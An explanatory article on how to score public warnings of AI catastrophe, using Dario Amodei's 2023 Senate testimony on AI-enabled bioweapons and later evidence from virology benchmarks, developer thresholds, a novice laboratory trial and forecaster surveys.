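# Capability arrival and realized harm in scoring warnings of AI catastrophe

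## What a catastrophe warning claims and how forecasts are scored

A catastrophe warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause very large harm, usually made to get someone to act. Such warnings are nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control once they outstripped human powers. Since about 2023, company heads and leading academics have warned governments of similar dangers, as well as engineered diseases and attacks on computer networks.

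Many warnings of AI catastrophe combine a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do with a prediction about the damage that may follow. Capability arrival is the point at which an AI system can do the dangerous thing the warning named, judged by a stated test. Realized harm is damage that occurred and that someone can trace to that capability. When the capability arrives without the harm, people disagree about whether the warning was any good, and the disagreement is harder to settle if companies or governments took precautions because of the warning.

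### The testimony of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term, and asked the senators to focus on the medium term, two to three years ahead. His main example was biological weapons. Some steps in making them require specialized knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply those steps. The systems of 2023 supplied some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces".

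He predicted an ability there. The missing pieces are the hard steps, and since existing systems could already do some of them badly, "all" presumably means a system that could take a user through every step with some reliability. He named no test for when a system had reached that point. In the next sentence he wrote that this "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" to mount a large attack. That is still a claim about who would be able to attack, softened further by "could", and not a prediction that anyone would.

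He based this on a trend in which, by his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Together, those rates multiply effective training compute by about 6 to 20 times a year. The trend doesn't show how much biology a model learns from each increase, so he relied on the experts' study for that.

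The condition makes the statement a conditional forecast, which forecasters normally leave unscored if the condition fails. Here it is not obvious what the condition governs. If "able" describes what the underlying model can do, then a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it is still able, and the condition makes little difference. If "able" describes what a member of the public can get out of the product, then the answer depends on the guardrails, and the forecast goes untested if they are good. Amodei's text supports either reading. The first is much easier to score, because a tester can switch off the safeguards and see what the model can do. (A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely once the capability exists, such as refusals, restricted access or the screening of orders for genetic material.) Anthropic's own study worked this way. *Frontier threats red teaming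 for AI safety* (2023), the company's account of the project, reports that the experts spent more than 150 hours probing the model through an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version.

The condition can also be partly met. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had already added mitigations to its own model, and that other actors might build a model from scratch, steal one or adapt an open-source one. Guardrails could therefore be in place at some companies and missing elsewhere, and he did not say how many gaps would count as "not put in place".

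### The spoken and printed versions

Most people who heard about the warning got a shorter version, and Amodei did some of the shortening himself. In his opening remarks, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he kept the "substantial risk" and the two to three years but dropped the condition. He also replaced the cautious sentence about widening the range of capable actors with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", though he mentioned the mitigations in Anthropic's own models a moment later. Under questioning, he described the biological risks from models as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end, when Senator Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do, Amodei gave the dates as 2025, 2026 or possibly 2024. He also restored the condition, saying that without something to restrain what people could do with AI systems,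 "we're going to have a really bad time", which describes an unspecified bad outcome rather than a capability.

The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had already condensed the matter in his opening statement, saying that several witnesses put "some of the biological, most severe dangers" two years away.

Reporters worked from Amodei's spoken words. Kasperowicz (2023), in the Fox News story *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, quoted the spoken sentence in full, so his story has the same gap. The Washington Times (2023) kept the "substantial risk" and the date but opened by stating that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". For Reuters, Bartz (2023), in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, joined two of Amodei's remarks in a way that removed both the probability and the date, though she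 did report his view that AI could not yet help build such a weapon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) was shorter still and gave the biological risk no date beyond "medium term". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, a Washington Post story reprinted by an Indianapolis business paper, reported that Amodei "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. It included a version of the condition, but several paragraphs earlier and in a separate quotation.

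Although none of these reporters misquoted him badly, a reader of the news in July 2023 could reasonably have taken the warning as an unconditional forecast of AI-assisted bioweapons by 2026, and would have graded it differently from someone who had read the written text. Anthropic, writing the day after the hearing, kept the condition ("if unmitigated") and called the effects "likely small today".

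### From capability to harm

An AI system that fills in every missing piece causes no harm until somebody gets its help, decides to use it, and succeeds. For a catastrophe, the result must also be large. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and cover a single period of a few years.

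| Link | What has to happen | Chance before the capability arrives | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can supply all the hard steps | 0.3 | 1 |
| Access | People who might want mass death can get that help | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempt | One of them seriously tries | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Success | The attempt yields a working weapon, and they release it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harm | The release kills on a very large scale | 0.5 | 0.5 |
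| Product | | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

When the capability arrives, its probability rises from 0.3 to 1, which more than triples the probability of catastrophe. That probability is still 1 in 1,000, so someone who warned of the capability and someone who expected no attack could both have been right.

The example favors the calm view in two ways, because it covers one short period and treats the later links as fixed. Amodei took up both points in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the people able to make a plague have mostly been educated and disciplined, with much to lose, and so have seldom wanted to. AI could break that pattern by giving a virologist's skill to a disturbed person who wants to make one but lacks the training. On that argument, the capability also raises the chance of an attempt. He thought the best objection to his worry was that violent people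 might not choose this method, since it takes months of patience, may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at a particular victim. He would bet against attacks coming as soon as they became widely possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major one across millions of people over a few years.

Very small individual risks can add up to a substantial one. Suppose that 5 million people could misuse such a system, and that each has a one in 100 million chance per year of doing so successfully. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then about 5% a year, and about 22% over five years. These figures are invented too, and nobody has good ones for the real chance of an attempt.

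The last two links are also less closely connected than people tend to assume. Amodei's essay gives the example of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which obtained the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attempt succeeded, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. A contagious agent could have done far worse, but the group was unable to make or obtain one.

Safeguards act on particular links. Refusals and filters act on access, while screening orders for genetic material acts on success, however the buyer learned what to order. In June 2026, Amodei signed an open letter with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI urging Congress to require screening of the trade in synthetic materials that could be used in bioweapons (Fortune, 2026). A company has far more influence over its own model's refusals than over who sells DNA. If measures like these keep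 the later links low, the product stays low even though the capability is 1, and an observer sees only that no catastrophe happened.

### Forecasts and warnings

A forecaster tries to state how likely an event is, while someone who issues a warning wants the listener to act, and may have good reason to warn about an event they think is improbable. For example, a $1 billion precaution that would reliably prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss exceeds one in a thousand. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should therefore warn loudly, even though they think there is a 99% chance that the loss would not happen even without the precaution.

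Amodei told the senators that he was there to "warn about risks", and he asked the government to secure the supply of advanced chips, protect trained models from theft, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund better ways of measuring what models can do. He wrote that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. He was therefore partly trying to change the future he described, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.

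A speaker who wants action benefits from vivid words, and the Washington Post reporter noted that skeptics suspect talking up the power of AI helps companies sell it. This suspicion is hard to confirm or dispel while speakers give probabilities only in words. The spoken testimony alone includes "substantial risk", "likely" and "some chance". In ordinary use "likely" means more than half, but the other two could mean almost any probability.

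Intelligence analysts ran into this problem decades ago. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates for many years, described how he and his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65-35 in favor, but when he asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

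### Putting a number on it

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
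|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 30% and reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she reports 70% to get attention, it rises to 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.37. A warning in words doesn't create the same incentive against exaggeration, because the speaker and her critics can each decide afterwards what the words meant.

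If Amodei's "substantial risk" meant 30%, his forecast would score 0.49 once the capability arrived, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got for an uninformed forecast of 50%. If it meant 70%, he would score 0.09. Both readings are defensible, because what counts as substantial depends on the event. A substantial risk of rain might be 30%, and a substantial risk of bankruptcy perhaps 10%.

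Other witnesses have been more exact. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators his personal guess was "about 50%" that by the end of 2028 AI companies would succeed in training AI systems to do all of AI research. The probability is clear, though people may well argue about what counts as all of AI research. The forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so it can neither help nor hurt his record much. Separate probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2030 would have given a later scorer more to assess.

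A single forecast can look right or wrong by luck, even if it gives a probability. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events to which they give a 30% chance happen, which can only be judged over a long record. A calibrated forecaster who made 20 such forecasts would expect six to come true, and four or eight would not be surprising. With one forecast, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, so it cannot match 30%. One event does provide a little evidence. If it occurs, it favors a forecaster who said 70% over one who said 30% by odds of 7 to 3, and a reader should update by about that much. Calibration is especially hard to judge for catastrophe warnings, because each speaker issues few of them and the catastrophes, if they come, are rare.

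The score also depends on which event the 0 or 1 records. Suppose that within the three years an AI system passes an agreed test for the missing pieces, but nobody mounts a biological attack. Someone who reads "substantial risk" as a 70% chance of the capability will score the warning at 0.09, while someone who reads it as a 70% chance of an attack will score it at 0.49. If both read the phrase as 30%, the scores swap. A third person might decline to score the warning because its written condition was not met, since companies did put guardrails in place. The three could argue for a long time about Amodei's judgment without noticing that they had not agreed on which link to score.

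## Did the capability arrive? The case of biological weapons

Amodei did not say how to tell whether AI could supply all the missing pieces of a biological weapon, so people who want to score his warning have had to choose a test. Researchers have compared AI models with virologists on hard questions about laboratory work, and by the summer of 2025 a model had outscored most virologists. The companies that build the models have judged, from a mixture of evidence, whether each new one could help an amateur make a weapon, and by the same summer two leading companies had added safeguards because they could not rule this out. That summer a nonprofit also put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with AI, and counted how many could do the work. The novices with AI did no better overall than those without it.

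### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks AI scores on the test, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find by searching the web. This knowledge is close to the specialized knowledge Amodei described to the senators.

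Virologists find the questions hard too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of the AI model Beam, gives the experts' score as 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most expected an AI to first match the best of five teams of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025, months after the survey, in a comparison run with the biosecurity group SecureBio. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions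 in their own specialties.

By this test, the capability arrived 21 months after the testimony, slightly sooner than the two to three years Amodei estimated, and most of the surveyed specialists were wrong by at least five years.

Scoring better than the experts was a lower bar than it sounds, though. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 48% in TakeOverBench's listing. That is probably well over double what virologists manage, but the model still missed more than half the questions. A beginner might follow a bad answer that a virologist might notice. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not cover obtaining supplies, avoiding the police or releasing anything. The Beam developers describe it as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge" and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A model can therefore pass it without supplying "all" the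 pieces, as Amodei put it.

### The developers' thresholds

Several AI companies have published frameworks that set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In 2025 Anthropic's framework required protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

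In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to carry those protections. The company had tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe it, and set it virology and DNA-screening tasks. In the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it concluded that it could not rule out help on the scale the framework described. Jared Kaplan, then Anthropic's chief scientist, went a little further in a news report that Longterm Wiki reposted, saying that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices and that the company's modeling suggested that using it to make a dangerous virus "might be possible".

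OpenAI moved in the same direction in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its own framework, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High level and was taking a precaution.

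Neither company had announced that the capability was there. "Unable to rule out" is a low bar, which suits decisions about safeguards because a needless filter does far less harm than a missing one, but it makes a poor scoring rule. Suppose a company adds protections whenever it thinks there is at least a one in five chance that a model has the capability. If many of its decisions fall near that minimum, a scorer who counted each one as an arrival would be wrong most of the time.

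By 2026 Anthropic was making a firmer claim about one kind of weapon. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it said the limiting factor for novel weapons is rare expert talent, which the model would have to replace.

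*CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the lower threshold in April 2026. The model could provide specific information that saved even experts substantial time. The same notes report that Anthropic still considered the risk of catastrophe in this category "very low but not negligible". In the chain of steps from capability to harm, Anthropic was putting the probability of the first step at or near 1 and the product of all the steps close to 0.

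Even so, some doubt remained about the lower threshold. When Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, Anthropic said that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, wording that could reflect precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, which is nearly the same question as whether the model meets the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again uses "treat".

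The company has continued to judge that its models fall short of the threshold for novel weapons, though with less confidence than before. It called the verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold because persistent weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce experts. In November it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

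The verdicts on novel weapons have little bearing on Amodei's 2023 warning, which was about more people becoming able to mount an attack. A disturbed amateur able to attack with a known pathogen would be enough to fulfil it. Mythos 5.2's failure to reach the higher threshold therefore doesn't count against Amodei, because he had not predicted that a model would reach it.

The lower threshold matches Amodei's warning, but using it as the test has two problems. First, Amodei's own company judges whether the threshold has been met. Outsiders can read its reasons, and a positive finding hurts the company because filters annoy legitimate biologists and limit sales. But a finding of danger also supports what its chief executive has been saying since 2023. Second, companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes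 since the last report, so a scorer who relies on this report or a later one has to note which version of the threshold applied at the time.

A positive finding also applies to the model itself, and the public may not be able to get the same capability from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, with strong biology safeguards, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. What the public can get from Fable therefore depends on how well its safeguards hold.

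### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Neither a quiz nor a company's judgment measures uplift directly.

The early uplift studies mostly had people write plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed them. The research organization RAND had asked 45 participants to plan an attack, some with AI and the internet and some with the internet alone. OpenAI had run a similar exercise with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. AI did not produce a statistically significant advantage in either study. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They also argued that obtaining information is only an early stage, since an attacker still needs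 materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Nobody had measured whether AI helped with those.

That was a fair reading at the time, though the OpenAI study had used GPT-4, a much weaker model than o3. The objection about hands-on skill held up better, and the nonprofit Active Site tested it the following summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters off.

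Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions, from late June to late August 2025. The researchers supplied a full laboratory and the materials but no instructions, and set five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The assessors did not know which participants had access to AI. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

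| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The single-task figures come from Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The bottom row represents four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it, so different luck for two participants could have reversed the order.

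The trial had too few successes to provide much information about moderate effects. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 153 people would have been plenty at those rates. At the rates they observed, a real doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, would have reached statistical significance only 36% of the time.

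Some of the other results do favor AI. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect was positive. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. It is reasonable to conclude that mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat but did not turn them into competent virologists. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of two trials published that February, counts both trials among the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory with evidence on this question.

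### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which had 77 people predict the result before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues published the median predictions for the share of novices finishing all three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | With AI and internet | With internet only |
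|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people forget how long it took to learn something they now do every day. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

The forecasters expected AI to raise novices' success rate from 12% to 27%. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would have succeeded, but four did. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the belief that AI had made the work feasible for ordinary beginners by mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI multiplied the success rate, because the forecast ratio of a little more than two lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

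The institute also collected forecasts of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small move for people who had just learned that AI helped novices much less than they thought. It is partly explained by their definition of "human-caused", which includes laboratory accidents unrelated to amateurs using chatbots. They were also making predictions for 2028, when the models would be better. And their answers to a hypothetical question suggest that they never attributed most of the risk to novices. If a repeat trial in 2026 found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise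 from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a fivefold gain in novices' skill multiplies the risk from novices by five and leaves every other source of risk unchanged, then novices accounted for about a third of the original estimate. This is a rough inference from two medians, but it shows how someone could take the trial seriously and barely change their mind about epidemics.

The two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Most of the specialists and superforecasters who forecast results on the Virology Capabilities Test thought the models would need five more years, but the models needed months. A similar panel then thought those models would help beginners far more than they did. Anyone who scored Amodei's warnings against expert opinion would have wrongly judged him too alarmist about test scores and then, a few months later, too cautious about laboratory skill.

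### Benchmark scores and uplift

o3 matched a top team of virologists in April, but novices with access to it mostly failed in July. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons.

Specialists write the questions in a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which facts matter, phrase the question and judge the reply. When assembling DNA, people using the models put in their first requests sooner than those without them, but asked for the right things no more often, because the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials.

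Some of the skill is also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone do a delicate procedure teaches more than reading about it. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users came to think the models helped them less, while the people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Many participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images are an obvious way to get help with a failing experiment and 172 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test depend on them. However, the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest, which is some evidence against this explanation.

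The trial cannot show which of the three explanations is right, and each has different implications for the warning. If novices failed because the models made mistakes, better models should narrow the gap fairly quickly. If they failed because they were poor at using AI, a determined attacker with months to practice would get more out of the same models than the trial suggests. If physical skill was the main obstacle, better answers may not help much, and Amodei's emphasis on missing knowledge was somewhat misplaced.

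It is also unclear whether the trial made the work easier or harder than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site provided the equipment and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But the participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, thought that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. The same author pointed out that the trial covered only one kind of threat. It included nobody like a graduate student who has good laboratory skills and lacks only some specialized knowledge, although such a person is closer to the one Amodei described as missing a few pieces.

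On a screen, novices gain much more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks that they did entirely on computers. The multiple is easy to misread. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of that study, gives the underlying rates as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the assisted novices were usually wrong. (Dividing those two rates gives 3.4, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.)

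More recent evidence also comes from written work. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants drew up a virology protocol, and experts counted the critical errors, those serious enough to make it fail. Participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with the new model, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 11.6 with only the internet. That is a large and fairly steady improvement, but a protocol with 4.3 critical errors would still fail, and nobody tested the protocols in a laboratory.

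A repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models would help most, but nobody seems to have published one. Once the forecasters knew the 2025 outcome, they expected 7% of novices with AI to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The obstacles are mostly practical. The first trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good benchmark, but it took four people over a year. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR's author proposed two such trials a year to check what the benchmarks seem to show.

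### The 2025–2026 window

Two to three years from Amodei's testimony is July 2025 to July 2026, and when senators pressed him he named 2025, 2026 or possibly 2024. Measured by what models know, the capability arrived within the calendar years he named. By the developers' thresholds, it may have arrived in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule it out, and it probably had by the spring of 2026, when the company thought a model had likely crossed the threshold for known weapons.

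The laboratory evidence covers only the beginning of the period. Active Site's sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, on either side of the two-year mark, and showed that the models of that time did not make novices capable. By the three-year mark Anthropic had released Mythos 5, and no comparable study has measured what a novice can do with it. A scorer who insists on the laboratory test should record a no for the summer of 2025 and leave the rest of the forecast open. Scoring the forecast as a failure would extend a result for o3 and Claude Opus 4 to every model released in the following year.

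Amodei's wording supports more than one of these tests. The Virology Capabilities Test and the developers' assessments are the most direct evidence on his claim that AI would supply the missing pieces, and he was largely right about that. He also claimed that this could widen the range of people able to attack. The best evidence on that claim comes from the laboratory, and so far he has not been shown to be right.

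Some of this argument would have been unnecessary if the warning had included a test for the capability. Righetti, who also helped to run the Active Site trial, proposed one in 2025. His threshold is met if a randomized trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel finds AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". He estimated that crossing this threshold without new safeguards would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

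No ethics board is likely to let novices practice on influenza, so anyone applying Righetti's test would need a safer substitute. Active Site used a harmless virus, which is also generally simpler to make than influenza. Most forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to build influenza. If they are right, the trial is a usable substitute. In the 2025 figures, the AI group finished 1.4 percentage points behind the internet group, whereas Righetti's threshold requires a 10-point gain.

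## What the absence of harm shows

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a mass-casualty biological attack in which AI helped the attacker. No government seems to have stated this outright, so the conclusion rests on people who would have mentioned such an attack and described none. In September, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen reviewed terrorists' use of weapons of mass destruction in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2026) and found only crude weapons that killed few people. The same month, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there was still time to build defenses before AI-enabled bioweapons became "demonstrably effective". In October, Panjabi (2026) asked for clear triggers for action "before a crisis" in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*.

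Terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons were rare long before AI could help with them. By Bergen's account, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a US government researcher who worked on biological weapons had sent them. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the victims died from the blasts, not the gas. The Islamic State once controlled a population larger than New York City's but produced only weak mustard gas. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

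Bergen attributes this record to the difficulty of the work, which he expects AI and synthetic biology to reduce. He knows that earlier alarms were false. After September 2001, the US government was so preoccupied with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction that it went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. He takes the present alarm more seriously because it comes from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. This reason is fairly weak because those leaders have their own interests.

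The decades before AI could help with such attacks give a baseline for how often they happen without it, but they can't count against a warning about what happens afterwards. About 20 months without an attack bear on Amodei's warning if the capability arrived in April 2025, when o3 matched a top team of virologists, but only about eight months do if it arrived a year later, with Claude Mythos Preview.

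The record could also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the chikungunya virus circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or a market, so even the cause of a pandemic that kills millions may never be settled. Failed attempts are easier to miss than successful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly data on states' use of AI.

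### The size of the risk

How much 20 months without harm should count against a warning depends on how much harm the people who gave it expected. The best figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the survey already mentioned for its poor forecasts of AI's virology scores. Its specialists and superforecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%, and 1.5% when asked to suppose that AI had matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

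In a second scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median specialist put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

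The figures are less precise than they look. Oddly, the specialists estimated a lower risk when half of the public could make influenza (1.25%) than when a model had passed a written test (1.5%), probably because people can't reliably distinguish probabilities that close together. Some of the specialists also came from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously.

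A later result raises more doubt about the 1.5%. Its condition had been met by April 2025, but the 77 people the institute surveyed that summer, during the laboratory trial, gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The two surveys used different panels, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. Still, people may react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to a real one.

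Even so, a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would be serious. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. That is reason enough to act on the warning, even though such an event would still be unlikely in any given year.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose one person believes AI has raised the annual risk to 1.5%, and another believes it is still 0.3%. (The survey asked only about 2028, so applying its figures to every year is an assumption.) Under Bayes' rule, an observer who sees what happened should multiply the odds between the two views by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave to the outcome.

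The first person gave a quiet year a probability of 0.985, and the second gave it 0.997. After one quiet year, an observer who began with even odds between the two estimates should have odds of 0.985 to 0.997, or about 49.7 to 50.3. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same ratio, about 0.988. It would take about 190 quiet years to make the higher estimate of risk ten times less credible relative to the lower one. The 20 quiet months since April 2025 reduce the probability that the higher estimate is right from 50% to about 49.5%.

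A bolder warning is much easier to test. The table compares each of four warnings with the same rival estimate of 0.3% a year, again starting from even odds.

| Annual risk according to the warning | Credence in the warning after one quiet year | Quiet years needed to cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 49.7% | 190 |
| 5% | 48.8% | 48 |
| 10% | 47.4% | 22 |
| 50% | 33.4% | 3.3 |

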